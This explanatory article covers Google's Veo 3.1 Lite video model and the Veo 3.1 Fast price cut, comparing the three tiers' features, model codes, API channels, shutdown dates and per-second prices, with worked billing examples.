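# Veo 3.1 Lite pricing and the Veo 3.1 Fast price cut

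## What Google announced and the terms needed to follow it

On 31 March 2026, Google released Veo 3.1 Lite, a video generation model for software developers, at prices starting from $0.05 per second of video. In the same announcement, Google said it would cut the price of Veo 3.1 Fast, an existing, more expensive model, on 7 April. Both belong to Google DeepMind's Veo family of models, which turn a written description or a still picture into a short video clip with sound. Developers call the models from their own programs and build the clips into their products. With the release of Lite, they can choose from three versions of Veo 3.1, each at a different price level.

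Google made the announcement in a short blog post, *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*. The company offered Lite for "high-volume video applications", at less than half the cost of Fast and the same speed. The timing drew as much notice as the model because OpenAI had given up its video product Sora a week earlier. Logan Kilpatrick of Google began his own post about Lite with "Video's here to stay", as quoted in TestingCatalog's *Google launches Veo 3.1 Lite at half price of Veo 3.1 Fast*.

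Lite's price matters most to "high-volume" buyers. Someone who wants a single clip for a presentation will hardly notice whether it costs 40 cents or 80, but a company whose app makes 10,000 eight-second clips a month will pay $4,000 at Lite's lowest price, and every additional cent per second adds $800. Google's *Release notes* for developers also mention rapid iteration, which means making many cheap drafts before settling on one, and the blog post included a demonstration app for this. Lite was not aimed at consumers. Android Authority's *Google introduces a new video generation model as OpenAI shutters Sora app* (2026) notes that Lite was missing from the Gemini app, Google's chatbot for the general public, and suggests that its clips are better suited to animating websites and app interfaces than to making films.

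### Veo and its three tiers

A developer can request a Veo clip of 4, 6 or 8 seconds. Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1* lists the same lengths for all three models, at 24 frames per second, so the longest single clip has 192 frames. The picture can be wide (16:9) or upright for a phone (9:16). It has either 720 or 1080 lines (720p or 1080p), and some models also offer the much finer 4K. Clips come with sound, and *Google Veo 3.1 Advances Generative Video in Flow and Vertex* (Parisi, 2025) described audio ranging from dialogue to sound effects when Veo 3.1 first appeared.

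Lite supports both text-to-video, which generates a clip from a written prompt alone, and image-to-video, which also uses a starting image. Developers who want more than eight seconds of video have to join clips or use video extension, which continues a clip the model has already made but is not available in Lite.

Despite its separate name, Lite is an addition to the Veo 3 series and is based on Veo 3, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026). A model card is a document in which a developer describes what a model does and how it performed in tests. DeepMind refers readers to the older Veo 3 card for the architecture, training data and hardware, and does not explain in the new card why Lite can sell for so much less.

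In *Google commits to video generation, announces Veo 3.1 Lite*, Li ranks Lite below Fast and Veo 3.1 at the top. Google uses "Veo 3.1" for both the whole family and its most expensive member, so "Standard Veo 3.1" is a clearer name for the top tier. Google's price list uses a similar name.

Google Cloud's *Google models* describes standard Veo 3.1, Fast and Lite in one line each, and all three descriptions include the phrase "high quality". The description of Fast adds low latency, meaning a shorter wait between the request and the finished clip, and the one for Lite adds low cost. If Lite does run at the same speed as Fast, the name "Fast" distinguishes that model only from standard Veo 3.1, and the reason to pay more for Fast than for Lite has to be features, such as 4K output, or better clips.

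### Where developers find the models, and how Google bills

Google sells Veo to developers through two easily confused channels. One is the Gemini API, a pay-as-you-go interface. A developer's program sends a request to an endpoint, which is an address together with a model code such as `veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview`, and later collects the clip. Google AI Studio, a web page where people can try the Gemini API's models without writing a program, belongs to the same channel.

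The other channel is Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for business customers, which Google renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026. Vertex AI has its own price list and model codes; Lite's code there is `veo-3.1-lite-generate-001`. Google Cloud states that the Gemini API is not one of its offerings and has separate terms of service. A launch date, feature or shutdown notice that is correct for one channel may therefore be wrong for the other, and a good deal of confusion about Veo comes from applying information about one channel to both.

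Google uses the word "tier" for types of customer as well as for the three versions of Veo 3.1. Its Gemini API price page lists free, paid and enterprise tiers, and the enterprise tier runs on the business platform. Only paying customers can use Veo 3.1, which the price table marks "Not available" on the free tier. They also get higher rate limits (caps on how many requests they can send in a given time), and Google promises not to use their content to improve its products.

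Google charges for Veo by the second of finished video, whereas it charges for its text models by the million tokens, the fragments of words that those models read and write. At $0.05 per second, a four-second clip costs $0.20, a six-second clip $0.30 and an eight-second clip $0.40.

The per-second unit has confused at least one developer, who complained on Google's forum, in *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, that the model menu in AI Studio listed $0.05 as the price of a video but a single eight-second clip cost $0.40. This is one person's report, but the charge matches the per-second price, and a reply in the thread promised to look into a clearer display. The charge also shows that Veo clips made in AI Studio are not free, although a note on the price page describes AI Studio as free of charge.

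### Preview and general availability

Google launches models in two stages, preview and general availability. Customers can use a preview model, but Google warns that it may change before it becomes stable and that it has tighter rate limits. A generally available model is one that Google considers ready for production, meaning use in a working product with real customers. Google Cloud still lets customers use preview models of this kind in production or commercially, under special terms for products that are not yet generally available.

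Veo 3.1's release stage depends on the channel. On Vertex AI, standard Veo 3.1 and Fast have been generally available since 17 November 2025, and Google Cloud says it will not retire them there before 4 May 2027. Lite was still in preview on Vertex AI at the end of November 2026, with no retirement date. On the Gemini API, all three models had "preview" in their codes. Google's blog post about Lite mentioned only the "paid tier", but HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model* (2026) reposted the summary line, which has the phrase "paid preview".

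On 30 September 2026, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, an independent tracker of Google's documentation, recorded that Google now listed all three Veo 3.1 codes on the Gemini API for shutdown on 22 October. The entry had previously been "No shutdown date announced", so developers had about three weeks' notice. Some had only recently moved to these codes, because in June Google had told users of Veo 2 and Veo 3, which it was closing, to move either to the Veo 3.1 preview codes or to the generally available models on the business platform.

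LLM Reference's directory entry *Veo 3.1 Lite* also gives 22 October as the day Lite was retired, but it has the model's release date wrong, so it is weak evidence for the shutdown. Google's release notes up to 13 October do not mention a shutdown. Most likely, the Gemini API no longer offers Veo 3.1 and Vertex AI is now the place to get it directly from Google, but a developer with a running product should check Google's deprecations page before relying on that. Google has meanwhile moved on to another video model on the Gemini API, Gemini Omni Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* dates the latest version, 1.2, to 5 November.

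### The order of events

The announcement makes more sense with the dates around it in view.

- **15 October 2025:** Google opened standard Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast to developers in paid preview, on the Gemini API and on Vertex AI.
- **31 March 2026:** Google released Lite on the Gemini API and in AI Studio, and gave notice of the price cut for Fast.
- **2 April 2026:** Lite reached Vertex AI in public preview, according to the release notes in Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI*. Google Cloud had set the same day as the deadline for moving from the preview endpoints of the two older models to the generally available ones.
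- **7 April 2026:** The lower prices for Fast were due to take effect.
- **8 April 2026:** Google DeepMind published Lite's model card.

Google's release notes for the Gemini API have an entry for Lite but none for the 7 April price cut to Fast. The cut is clear from Google's price page, which listed Fast at the reduced rates by August 2026.

### What Google left out

The text of Google's blog post gives no dollar figures and refers readers to the developer documentation for prices. Android Authority correctly reported Lite's prices as five cents per second for 720p video and eight cents for 1080p, but it listed Fast's old 1080p and 4K prices as the new ones.

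Google's one explicit comparison, that Lite is "less than 50% of the cost of Veo 3.1 Fast", was true only at 720p and only for the seven days before Google cut Fast's price. The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half* lists the prices before and after the cut. At 720p, Lite cost $0.05 per second, which was a third of Fast's original $0.15 and exactly half of its new price of $0.10. At 1080p, Lite cost $0.08 per second, which was slightly more than half of Fast's original $0.15 and two-thirds of its price after the cut. Anyone who still budgets by Google's claim will overestimate the savings from choosing Lite.

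Google also did not say how good the clips were. The Decoder noted at the time that the company had not specified any difference in quality between the three tiers. The blog post's phrase about balancing "practical utility with professional capabilities" can't be tested, and Google claimed equal speed without giving a time in seconds. The model card, released eight days later, gave the first figures on quality, which put Lite roughly level with Fast. Google DeepMind reported no such comparison with standard Veo 3.1, so developers could not use the card to judge whether the top tier is worth several times the price of Lite.

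## What each tier can do and which endpoint reaches it

Lite cannot produce 4K video or extend a clip. It probably cannot use reference images either, although Google's documentation is muddled about this. Otherwise the three tiers accept much the same requests and return the same kind of file, so a buyer who needs none of these features can choose on quality, price and how long Google will keep the model running.

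The table follows Google's guide for programmers, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, which has the fullest description. It also notes the few places where Google Cloud's shorter page for Vertex AI differs. Those differences matter more now that a new customer probably has to use Vertex AI.

| | Standard Veo 3.1 | Veo 3.1 Fast | Veo 3.1 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text, image, earlier Veo clip | Text, image, earlier Veo clip | Text, image (Vertex AI page unclear on images) |
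| Resolution | 720p, 1080p, 4K | 720p, 1080p, 4K (no 4K on Vertex AI page) | 720p, 1080p |
| Length | 4, 6 or 8 seconds; only 8 at 1080p or 4K | 4, 6 or 8 seconds; only 8 at 1080p or 4K | 4, 6 or 8 seconds; only 8 at 1080p |
| Aspect ratio | 16:9 or 9:16 | 16:9 or 9:16 | 16:9 or 9:16 |
| Sound | Always on | Always on | Always on |
| First and last frame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference images | Up to three | Up to three (Vertex AI page silent) | Probably not; documentation inconsistent |
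| Video extension | Yes, at 720p | Yes, at 720p | No |
| Clips per request | 1 on the Gemini API, up to 4 on Vertex AI | 1 on the Gemini API, up to 4 on Vertex AI | 1 on the Gemini API, up to 4 on Vertex AI |

The soundtrack comes inside the video file, so audio can be "Always on" even though Google Cloud marks it as "Not supported" for all three models. That label is in a list of separate input and output types, so it most likely means that a developer can't submit a sound file or get one back.

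Clips at 1080p must be eight seconds long, so a developer who wants four seconds has to generate eight and trim the result. Lite's cheapest 1080p clip therefore costs $0.64, compared with $0.20 for its shortest 720p clip.

Veo 3.1 Fast may not support 4K output on Vertex AI. Google's guide lists the same resolutions for Fast as for standard Veo 3.1, but Google Cloud lists only 720p and 1080p. If Google Cloud's list is right, Vertex AI customers who need 4K have to pay for standard Veo 3.1.

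### Longer clips and control over the picture

Video extension adds seven seconds at a time. The model continues the action from the last second (24 frames) of an existing clip, following a new prompt. Google allows up to 20 extensions, so an eight-second clip can grow to 148 seconds. The source must be a 720p clip made by Veo, and a developer must have generated or extended it within the past two days. A voice does not carry over well if it is silent during the source clip's final second.

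Reaching the full 148 seconds takes 21 requests, and each has to finish before the next can start. Google says each request takes from 11 seconds to 6 minutes, so the whole job would take between about four minutes and two hours.

Lite users can approximate an extension by saving the last frame of one clip, starting the next clip from it, and joining the two in editing software. All three tiers let a developer supply the first frame of a clip, or both the first and last frames, and the model generates the rest. Google suggests taking such a frame from an earlier clip. The join is likely to be rougher than a true extension because a still frame holds no motion or sound.

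The last frame works only with a first frame. A developer on Google's forum found that standard Veo 3.1 and Fast accepted the pair only for eight-second clips, a restriction Google's guide does not list.

### Where the documentation disagrees

Reference images show the model what a person, character or product looks like so that it can place that subject in a new scene, whereas a starting frame is the first image of the video itself. A shop that wants its actual shoe in every advertisement may choose its tier based on this feature.

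Google's table of request settings marks reference images "n/a" for Lite. But the same table requires Lite clips that use reference images to be eight seconds long, and its rule on showing people also mentions reference images. A second table repeats the length rule.

In the column for the older Veo 3, Google marks both reference images and extension "n/a" but still gives a length rule for each. The length rules were probably copied from one column to the next, which would make "n/a" the deliberate entry. Google's *Veo 3.1 Lite preview* (2026), the model's own page, is slight evidence against this explanation, because it lists 4K and extension as the features Lite lacks and does not mention reference images.

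Google Cloud's Vertex AI page mentions reference images for standard Veo 3.1, where they again require an eight-second clip, but not for Fast or Lite. Standard Veo 3.1 is the safer choice for products that depend on reference images, unless a test shows that a cheaper tier accepts them.

Even standard Veo 3.1 has refused requests that combine reference images with portrait video. In *Veo 3.1 Reference Images*, a thread on Google's forum, Duvnjak wanted product photos to appear in upright videos and modelled the requests on Google's sample code. Every request failed with a message that the "use case" was not supported, with no hint that the combination of settings was at fault. A Google employee eventually explained that reference images worked only in the wide 16:9 format and said that 9:16 would follow. Google's release notes for 13 January 2026 list more support for portrait video at all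 resolutions but don't mention reference images.

Google Cloud's entry for Lite also contradicts itself. It marks image input "Not supported" but a few lines later gives 20 MB as the maximum image size for image-to-video. "Not supported" is probably a mistake, because Google's Gemini API guide lists images among Lite's inputs, but that guide doesn't cover access through Google Cloud. A four-second Google Cloud request with an image attached would settle this for about 20 cents.

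### Model codes and launch stages

Each tier has one model code on Vertex AI and another on the Gemini API.

| Tier | Vertex AI code | Stage on Vertex AI | Gemini API code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Veo 3.1 | `veo-3.1-generate-001` | Generally available | `veo-3.1-generate-preview` |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | `veo-3.1-fast-generate-001` | Generally available | `veo-3.1-fast-generate-preview` |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | `veo-3.1-lite-generate-001` | Preview | `veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview` |

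A model code's ending doesn't reliably indicate whether it belongs to Vertex AI or the Gemini API. Vertex AI once had the same `veo-3.1-generate-preview` code as the Gemini API, but Google Cloud scheduled the Vertex AI version for removal on 2 April 2026, while the Gemini API version stayed available. A developer in Duvnjak's thread reported that sending a Veo 3.1 code ending in `-001` to the Gemini API produced a "not found" error, even though Veo 3 used the same `-001` code on both channels. Lite's code on Vertex AI also ends in `-001`, although the model is still in preview there.

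On Vertex AI, Google Cloud offers all three models only in the `us-central1` region, in the United States. Each model has a quota of 50 per minute. Google Cloud gives the unit as tokens, but the quota's name refers to requests, and a 50-token limit would make no sense for a video model. At four clips per request, 50 requests would yield 200 clips a minute, so a company that needs 10,000 clips a month could in principle order them all in under an hour. Four versions of a clip should cost four times as much as one.

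Google Cloud lists security controls for standard Veo 3.1 and Fast that are missing from Lite's entry, including data residency and customer-managed encryption keys. A bank or hospital may have to rule out Lite for this reason, whatever its price.

Releasebot's copy of Google's release notes has no entry about Veo between 27 October and 3 December 2026, so it doesn't show whether the Gemini API codes closed on 22 October or were kept open. A developer with an API key can find out by requesting the Gemini API's list of models, as Duvnjak did when checking for access.

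### One request from start to finish

Making a clip takes too long for a program to send a request and wait for the file, so Google starts a job and returns a reference that the program uses to collect the clip later. Google describes the procedure for the Gemini API as follows.

1. **Submit the request.** The program sends a message to a web address that contains the model code and ends in `:predictLongRunning`, with the developer's key attached. The message has two parts. `instances` holds the prompt and any pictures, and `parameters` holds settings such as resolution and length. The prompt can run to 1,024 tokens, several hundred English words, and can include lines of dialogue and descriptions of sounds.
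2. **Receive an operation name.** Google replies at once with the name of the job. There is no video yet.
3. **Poll until the job is done.** The program asks about that name at intervals, usually every ten seconds in Google's samples, until the field `done` is true.
4. **Download the clip.** The finished job contains a link to the video. Google deletes the file after two days, so the program has to save its own copy before then.

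Google says the wait for a video is between 11 seconds and 6 minutes, with the longest waits at peak hours, and that higher resolutions take longer. It gives this one range for all tiers, so the range can't be used to check the claim that Lite runs as fast as Fast. Because the wait can last minutes, an app may have to let customers leave and come back. According to Google's release notes, developers on the Gemini API have been able to replace polling with webhooks since 4 May 2026. Webhooks are messages that Google sends to the developer's server when a job finishes.

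Google's sample code for raw web requests puts images in a field called `inlineData`, but the developer in Duvnjak's thread found that the API rejected this and accepted `bytesBase64Encoded`, the format that Vertex AI uses. The developer also found that the last frame has to go in `instances` and that putting it in `parameters` causes an error.

A job can also end without a clip. Google screens prompts, uploaded photos and finished videos for offensive content, and checks whether a video reproduces material the model has memorized. Soundtrack problems can block a clip too, and Google says it does not charge when that happens. A program that makes clips in bulk should handle jobs that return no clip and record the reason.

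Clips from all three tiers carry SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated material. Anyone can check a video for it on Google's verification site.

### Restrictions on showing people

The `personGeneration` setting controls whether people may appear in a video. On the Gemini API, it can only be `allow_all` for text-to-video and extension, and only `allow_adult` for requests that include pictures. An app that animates family photographs might therefore fail on pictures of children, in any country or tier.

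Google permits only `allow_adult` for Veo 3.1 in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. As written, this conflicts with the rule that text-to-video accepts only `allow_all`. The regional rule presumably takes precedence, but developers with customers both inside and outside these regions should test the setting in each place before hard-coding it.

### Switching from one tier to another

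Within one channel, a change of tier can be as small as a change to one line. This is the line that moves a Vertex AI program from Fast to Lite:

```python
MODEL = "veo-3.1-lite-generate-001"  # before: "veo-3.1-fast-generate-001"
```

The prompt, aspect ratio and length can stay the same. A program that moves down to Lite must also stop requesting 4K and video extension, and should drop reference images unless a test shows that they work. Moving up from Lite is easier, because Fast and standard Veo 3.1 can do everything the guide lists for Lite.

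Sending the same prompt to another tier, such as moving from Lite to standard Veo 3.1, produces a new take of the scene rather than a higher-quality copy of the first clip. Veo accepts a `seed`, a number meant to make results more repeatable, but Google says it improves consistency only slightly and does not guarantee it. Supplying the same first and last frames to both models is a better way to keep the composition.

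Moving from the Gemini API to Vertex AI takes more work. Developers need a Google Cloud account, a new endpoint URL and a model ID ending in `-001`, and they must accept different terms of service. The request body should need less rewriting, because the developer in Duvnjak's thread found that Veo on the Gemini API already used Vertex AI's format.

### The closing of Veo 2 and Veo 3

On 15 June 2026, Google announced in its release notes that it would shut down Veo 2, Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast on the Gemini API on 30 June. It shut down Veo 2 on that date, according to a later change to the model's documentation page that Tech Dev Notes recorded. Google Cloud set the same retirement date for Veo 3 on Vertex AI, eleven months after its general release there.

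Google's guide listed these three models as "Stable", and their codes ended in `-001`, so none was a preview model. A stable label on the Gemini API thus gave customers little protection, and one of the two replacements Google offered them was in preview.

Switching to the preview codes needed the smaller change, but teams that did so faced another shutdown date less than four months later, while those that moved to Vertex AI got models that Google Cloud has promised not to retire before 4 May 2027. Google Cloud notes that models may stay on the Gemini API after they leave Vertex AI, but Google planned for Veo 3.1 to leave the Gemini API first.

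Google can retire a model with less disruption by automatically redirecting requests to a newer one, as it did in October 2026 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, a text model. For Veo 2 and Veo 3, however, it told developers to change their code "to avoid service interruptions", which implies that old requests would fail. According to Tech Dev Notes, the shutdown entries for Veo 3.1 now name Gemini Omni Flash as the replacement. Google introduced that model through a different interface, so developers will probably have to rewrite their requests.

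Customers who buy Veo through another company can get even less warning. Leonardo AI's *Deprecations & Changes* (2026) announced on 5 May that requests to its image and video platform using Veo preview names would fail after 13 May. One of the replacements it recommended was `veo-3.0-generate-001`, which Google closed seven weeks later, so users who had switched to it had to switch again.

The risk for a product built on Lite now lies with Vertex AI, where the model is still in preview. Google Cloud warns that preview products may have limited support and that changes to them may not be compatible with other preview versions. Sensible precautions are to keep the model code in a settings file, save every clip as it arrives and test the same requests on Fast. Fast costs twice as much at 720p, but it accepts Lite's settings and has a retirement date that a business can plan for.

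## What each tier costs and how to work out a bill

An eight-second clip at 720p costs $0.40 with Lite, $0.80 with Veo 3.1 Fast and $3.20 with standard Veo 3.1. The same clip cost $1.20 with Fast until Google's price cut took effect on 7 April 2026. These prices are for video with sound and are the same on the Gemini API and Vertex AI. Vertex AI also offers silent video at lower prices, which narrows the gap between standard Veo 3.1 and the other two tiers.

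### Prices per second

The table gives The Decoder's figures for video with sound, in dollars per second of finished video.

| Tier | Resolution | Before 7 April 2026 | From 7 April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 720p | $0.05 | $0.05 | None |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 1080p | $0.08 | $0.08 | None |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 720p | $0.15 | $0.10 | 33% lower |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1080p | $0.15 | $0.12 | 20% lower |
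| Veo 3.1 Fast | 4K | $0.35 | $0.30 | 14% lower |
| Standard Veo 3.1 | 720p and 1080p | $0.40 | $0.40 | None |
| Standard Veo 3.1 | 4K | $0.60 | $0.60 | None |

Before the price cut, Fast cost the same at 720p and 1080p. Now 1080p costs 20% more per second than 720p on Fast and 60% more on Lite. Standard Veo 3.1 costs the same at both resolutions and more only at 4K.

The cut also widened the price gap between Fast and standard Veo 3.1, whose price did not change. At 720p, standard Veo 3.1 used to cost 2.7 times as much as Fast and now costs four times as much. It costs eight times as much as Lite at 720p and five times as much at 1080p.

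Google's price list showed the lower rates for Fast by May 2026, and in August Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* listed the same rates for Vertex AI. Google's release notes list no later change to Veo's prices, but they omitted the April cut, so they could also have omitted a later one. Tech Dev Notes, which tracks the price page, logged two edits in September and did not mention Veo in either.

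A model with a listed price may no longer be on sale. In August, Google was still listing a price for Veo 2, which it had shut down on the Gemini API at the end of June. Veo 3.1 is probably no longer available on the Gemini API either, so a new customer should use the Vertex AI price list. Prices can differ between the two lists. Veo 2, for example, cost $0.35 per second on the Gemini API and $0.50 on Vertex AI.

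Google Cloud's price list also helps with two gaps in its model documentation. It lists a 4K price for Fast, which suggests that Vertex AI customers can get 4K from that tier after all, and it lists "Text/Image prompt" as the input for Lite. Price lists can contain mistakes, so a test request is worthwhile before building on either feature.

### Testing the "less than 50%" claim

Since 7 April, Google's claim that Lite costs less than half as much as Fast has no longer been true for video with sound. The ratio is different for silent video on Vertex AI. The table shows Lite's price as a share of Fast's.

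| | 720p | 1080p |
|---|---|---|
| With sound, before 7 April | 33% | 53% |
| With sound, from 7 April | 50% | 67% |
| Silent, on Vertex AI, August 2026 | 38% | 50% |

Before the cut, a customer who made both 720p and 1080p video would have paid less than half of Fast's price if more than a sixth of the seconds were at 720p. After the cut, no mix of resolutions with sound costs less than half of Fast's price. Google's claim still holds only for silent 720p video.

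The price cut halved the savings from choosing Lite over Fast at 720p. A company that makes 10,000 eight-second clips a month would have saved $8,000 a month by using Lite at the old prices, and would save $4,000 at the new ones. If it stays on Fast, its monthly bill falls by $4,000.

### From the price to the bill

The bill for a batch of identical clips is a single multiplication:

bill = price per second × seconds per clip × number of clips

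Google lists no separate charge for the prompt or for starting images, so a long prompt costs no more than a short one. When Google added image-to-video to the earlier Veo 3 models, it charged the same rate as for text-to-video, according to The Decoder's *Google Veo 3 adds 1080p, 9:16 video, and drops prices by half* (2025). The next table applies the formula to one clip with sound. It lists only eight-second clips at 1080p and 4K because Google offers no other length at those resolutions.

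| One clip | Lite | Fast | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, 720p | $0.20 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| 6 seconds, 720p | $0.30 | $0.60 | $2.40 |
| 8 seconds, 720p | $0.40 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| 8 seconds, 1080p | $0.64 | $0.96 | $3.20 |
| 8 seconds, 4K | Not offered | $2.40 | $4.80 |

For an app that needs only four-second clips, going from 720p to 1080p on Lite more than triples the cost, because the customer pays a higher rate for twice as many seconds.

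An order of 1,000 eight-second clips at 720p comes to 8,000 seconds of video, which costs $400 on Lite, $800 on Fast and $3,200 on standard Veo 3.1. Before the price cut, it would have cost $1,200 on Fast.

The bill for a job that mixes tiers or settings is the sum of the costs for each kind of clip. Suppose an advertising team makes 200 four-second drafts on Lite at 720p and then 20 eight-second clips on standard Veo 3.1 at 1080p. The drafts cost 0.05 × 4 × 200 = $40 and the final clips cost 0.40 × 8 × 20 = $64, so the team pays $104. If it made all 220 as eight-second clips on standard Veo 3.1 at 1080p, it would pay $704.

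The formula counts every clip a request produces, so a single Vertex AI request for four versions of an eight-second clip from standard Veo 3.1 costs $12.80. Veo 3 made eight-second clips by default, so a developer who wants four seconds can halve the bill by setting the length explicitly.

Video extension is harder to price because neither of Google's lists has a separate rate for it on Veo 3.1, and it is unclear whether Google charges only for the seven seconds each extension adds or for the whole lengthened clip. The difference is small for a few extensions but grows quickly. If Google charges only for new seconds, a clip extended to the 148-second maximum costs $14.80 on Fast and $59.20 on standard Veo 3.1. If it charges for the full clip at every step, the developer pays for 1,638 seconds, or $163.80 on Fast.

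The first reading is more natural because the model generates only the new part. Extending an eight-second Fast clip once would settle the question. The extension should cost $0.70, or $1.50 if Google counts the original seconds again.

### Silent video and other discounts

On the Gemini API, Veo 3.1 always generates sound, and Google lists only a price "with audio". Removing the soundtrack afterwards doesn't lower the bill. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud has a second set of prices for video without sound.

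| Price per second on Vertex AI | With sound | Silent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lite, 720p | $0.05 | $0.03 | 40% |
| Lite, 1080p | $0.08 | $0.05 | 38% |
| Fast, 720p | $0.10 | $0.08 | 20% |
| Fast, 1080p | $0.12 | $0.10 | 17% |
| Fast, 4K | $0.30 | $0.25 | 17% |
| Standard, 720p and 1080p | $0.40 | $0.20 | 50% |
| Standard, 4K | $0.60 | $0.40 | 33% |

The lowest price for any Veo 3.1 clip is $0.12, for four silent seconds from Lite at 720p. An eight-second silent Lite clip at 1080p costs $0.40, the same as a 720p clip of that length with sound. Many website backgrounds and app animations play muted, so a developer who makes them can leave out the sound and get 1080p for the same price.

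Leaving out sound saves the most on standard Veo 3.1. At 720p, standard costs four times as much as Fast with sound, but only two and a half times as much without it. A thousand silent eight-second clips at 720p cost $240 on Lite, $640 on Fast and $1,600 on standard. A buyer who plans to add music or a voice-over later should compare the tiers on these figures. It would also be wise to check that Google Cloud has applied the silent rate on the first invoice.

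Batch discounts do not cover Veo. Google's Batch service runs many text and image models at half price for customers who can wait for their results. On 1 April 2026, the day after Lite came out, Google added Flex, which is also half price and meant for work that isn't urgent, and Priority, which costs more than the normal rate. Google's price list has none of these options for Veo, and Google Cloud's list has no batch price for it either, so customers who can wait for their clips still pay the normal rate.

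Large customers may be able to pay less than the list price. Google mentions volume discounts for enterprise customers, and Google Cloud offers Flexible Savings Plans, which lower prices for customers who commit to a certain level of spending. These plans apply only to "eligible products", and Google Cloud doesn't specify in its price list whether Veo is one of them.

Upscaling might offer another saving. *Introducing Veo 3.1 Lite and a new Veo upscaling capability* (Gupta, 2026) announced a Vertex AI service that raises existing videos to 1080p or 4K, whichever model or camera made them. A developer could make a four-second clip on Lite at 720p and upscale it, avoiding the eight-second minimum. In April the service was open only to invited customers. Google Cloud's August price list had no entry for Veo upscaling, so it is not yet clear whether this route is cheaper than paying for 1080p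 directly.

### Why bills surprise people

The most common mistake is to read a price per second as a price per clip, and Google has encouraged it by labeling some prices "per video". The customer who posted *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"* complained about this for Lite. A developer raised the same problem with standard Veo 3.1 in *The documentation for Veo 3.1 using table is incostient*, a thread on Google's forum, asking why AI Studio listed a flat $0.40 per video when the documentation gave $0.40 per second.

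The documentation was right. Someone who budgets $400 for 1,000 eight-second clips from standard Veo 3.1, the top tier, will be billed $3,200. The $0.40 figure adds to the confusion because it is the price of one second from that tier and also of a complete eight-second clip from Lite.

Google Cloud's price list gives Veo prices "/ 1 count" without defining a count. It uses the same unit for image models, where a count is one image. For Veo, a count must mean one second, because the figures match the Gemini API's per-second prices.

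Other bills are harder to explain. *Veo-3.0-generate-001 & veo-3.0-fast-generate-001 pricing* (evenflow, late 2025) describes making two eight-second clips with Veo 3 and one with Veo 3 Fast. At the prices of the time, $0.40 and $0.15 per second, they should have cost $7.60, but the bill was $13.20. The usage page seemed to show three clips from each model, which would cost exactly $13.20 ($9.60 for Veo 3 and $3.60 for Veo 3 Fast).

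So Google had applied the right prices but billed for more clips than the customer recognised. The extra clips may have come from repeated requests or from an error in Google's count. A Google employee referred the customer to billing support, and the thread doesn't include an answer. A customer whose program logs every request and finished clip could at least tell which explanation is right.

Clips that Google's filters block should not add to the bill. On the Gemini API, Google has promised not to charge when a problem with the soundtrack stops a clip. On Vertex AI, Google Cloud charges only for requests that return 200, the standard web code for success. A Veo request can return 200 and still produce no clip, so this rule doesn't fully settle whether blocked clips are free. But Google bills Veo by the second of output, and a blocked job has none. Google charges full price for a clip that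 is generated but turns out badly.

Google added some protection against runaway spending on the Gemini API in March 2026, when it introduced spending caps for individual projects and whole billing accounts, along with a prepaid plan. The minimum prepayment fell from $10 to $5 in September, according to Tech Dev Notes. Five dollars buys twelve eight-second Lite clips at 720p, but only one from standard Veo 3.1. The prepaid plan applies only to the Gemini API, so a developer who has moved to Vertex AI should at least write a daily clip limit into their program.

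### The larger cut of September 2025

Google had cut Veo's prices much more deeply seven months earlier. When Veo 3 reached the Gemini API in July 2025, it cost $0.75 per second with sound, or $6 for an eight-second clip. Veo 3 Fast followed two weeks later at $0.40 per second. In September, Google lowered both prices, and The Decoder listed the changes.

| Price per second | Before September 2025 | After the cut | Change |
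|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3, with sound | $0.75 | $0.40 | 47% lower |
| Veo 3, silent | $0.50 | $0.20 | 60% lower |
| Veo 3 Fast, with sound | $0.40 | $0.15 | 63% lower |
| Veo 3 Fast, silent | $0.25 | $0.10 | 60% lower |

Google advertised that cut with a sample video prompt in which a rock climber tells the camera that Veo 3 is "like 50% cheaper". The cut was about 50% for Veo 3 with sound and larger for everything else. At the same time, Google added 1080p and vertical video and declared both models ready for production.

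The April 2026 cut took 5 cents per second off Fast at 720p, compared with 25 cents in the earlier cut. It left the top tier at the $0.40 per second that Google had set for Veo 3 in September. For 1,000 eight-second clips at 720p, the first cut lowered the Fast bill from $3,200 to $1,200, and the second lowered it to $800.

Google announced the April price cut only for Veo 3.1 Fast but also applied it to Veo 3 Fast. By May the two models had the same prices, so Veo 3 Fast customers could get the lower rate without switching, until Google shut down the model at the end of June and they had to move. The cut was smaller for silent video, which on Veo 3 Fast went from $0.10 to $0.08 per second at 720p and stayed at $0.10 at 1080p.

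For anyone who wants the cheapest Veo video with sound, the release of Lite mattered more than the cut to Fast. Lite lowered the minimum price at 720p from $0.15 to $0.05 per second, a 67% drop, slightly larger than Veo 3 Fast's price cut in September. Five minutes of video cost $225 at the launch price of Veo 3, Google's best model in July 2025, and $15 with Lite, its cheapest in March 2026. Five minutes on the top tier still costs $120.

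Individual developers could benefit from the lower minimum price. In evenflow's thread, another user called Veo 3 "way overpriced for an individual", even after the September cut, and refused to use the API for prototypes. Twenty trials of eight seconds each at 720p would have cost that user $64 on Veo 3 or $24 on Veo 3 Fast, while the same trials cost $8 on Lite.

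## Judging quality and the cost of a usable clip

Customers also pay for the clips they throw away, so a tier with a low price per second can still be expensive if most of its clips are bad. Tests so far show little sign of this with Lite. In those tests, its clips were close in quality to those from Veo 3.1 Fast, and standard Veo 3.1 was only slightly better than both, a far smaller difference than its price would suggest.

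### Google's comparison of Lite with Fast

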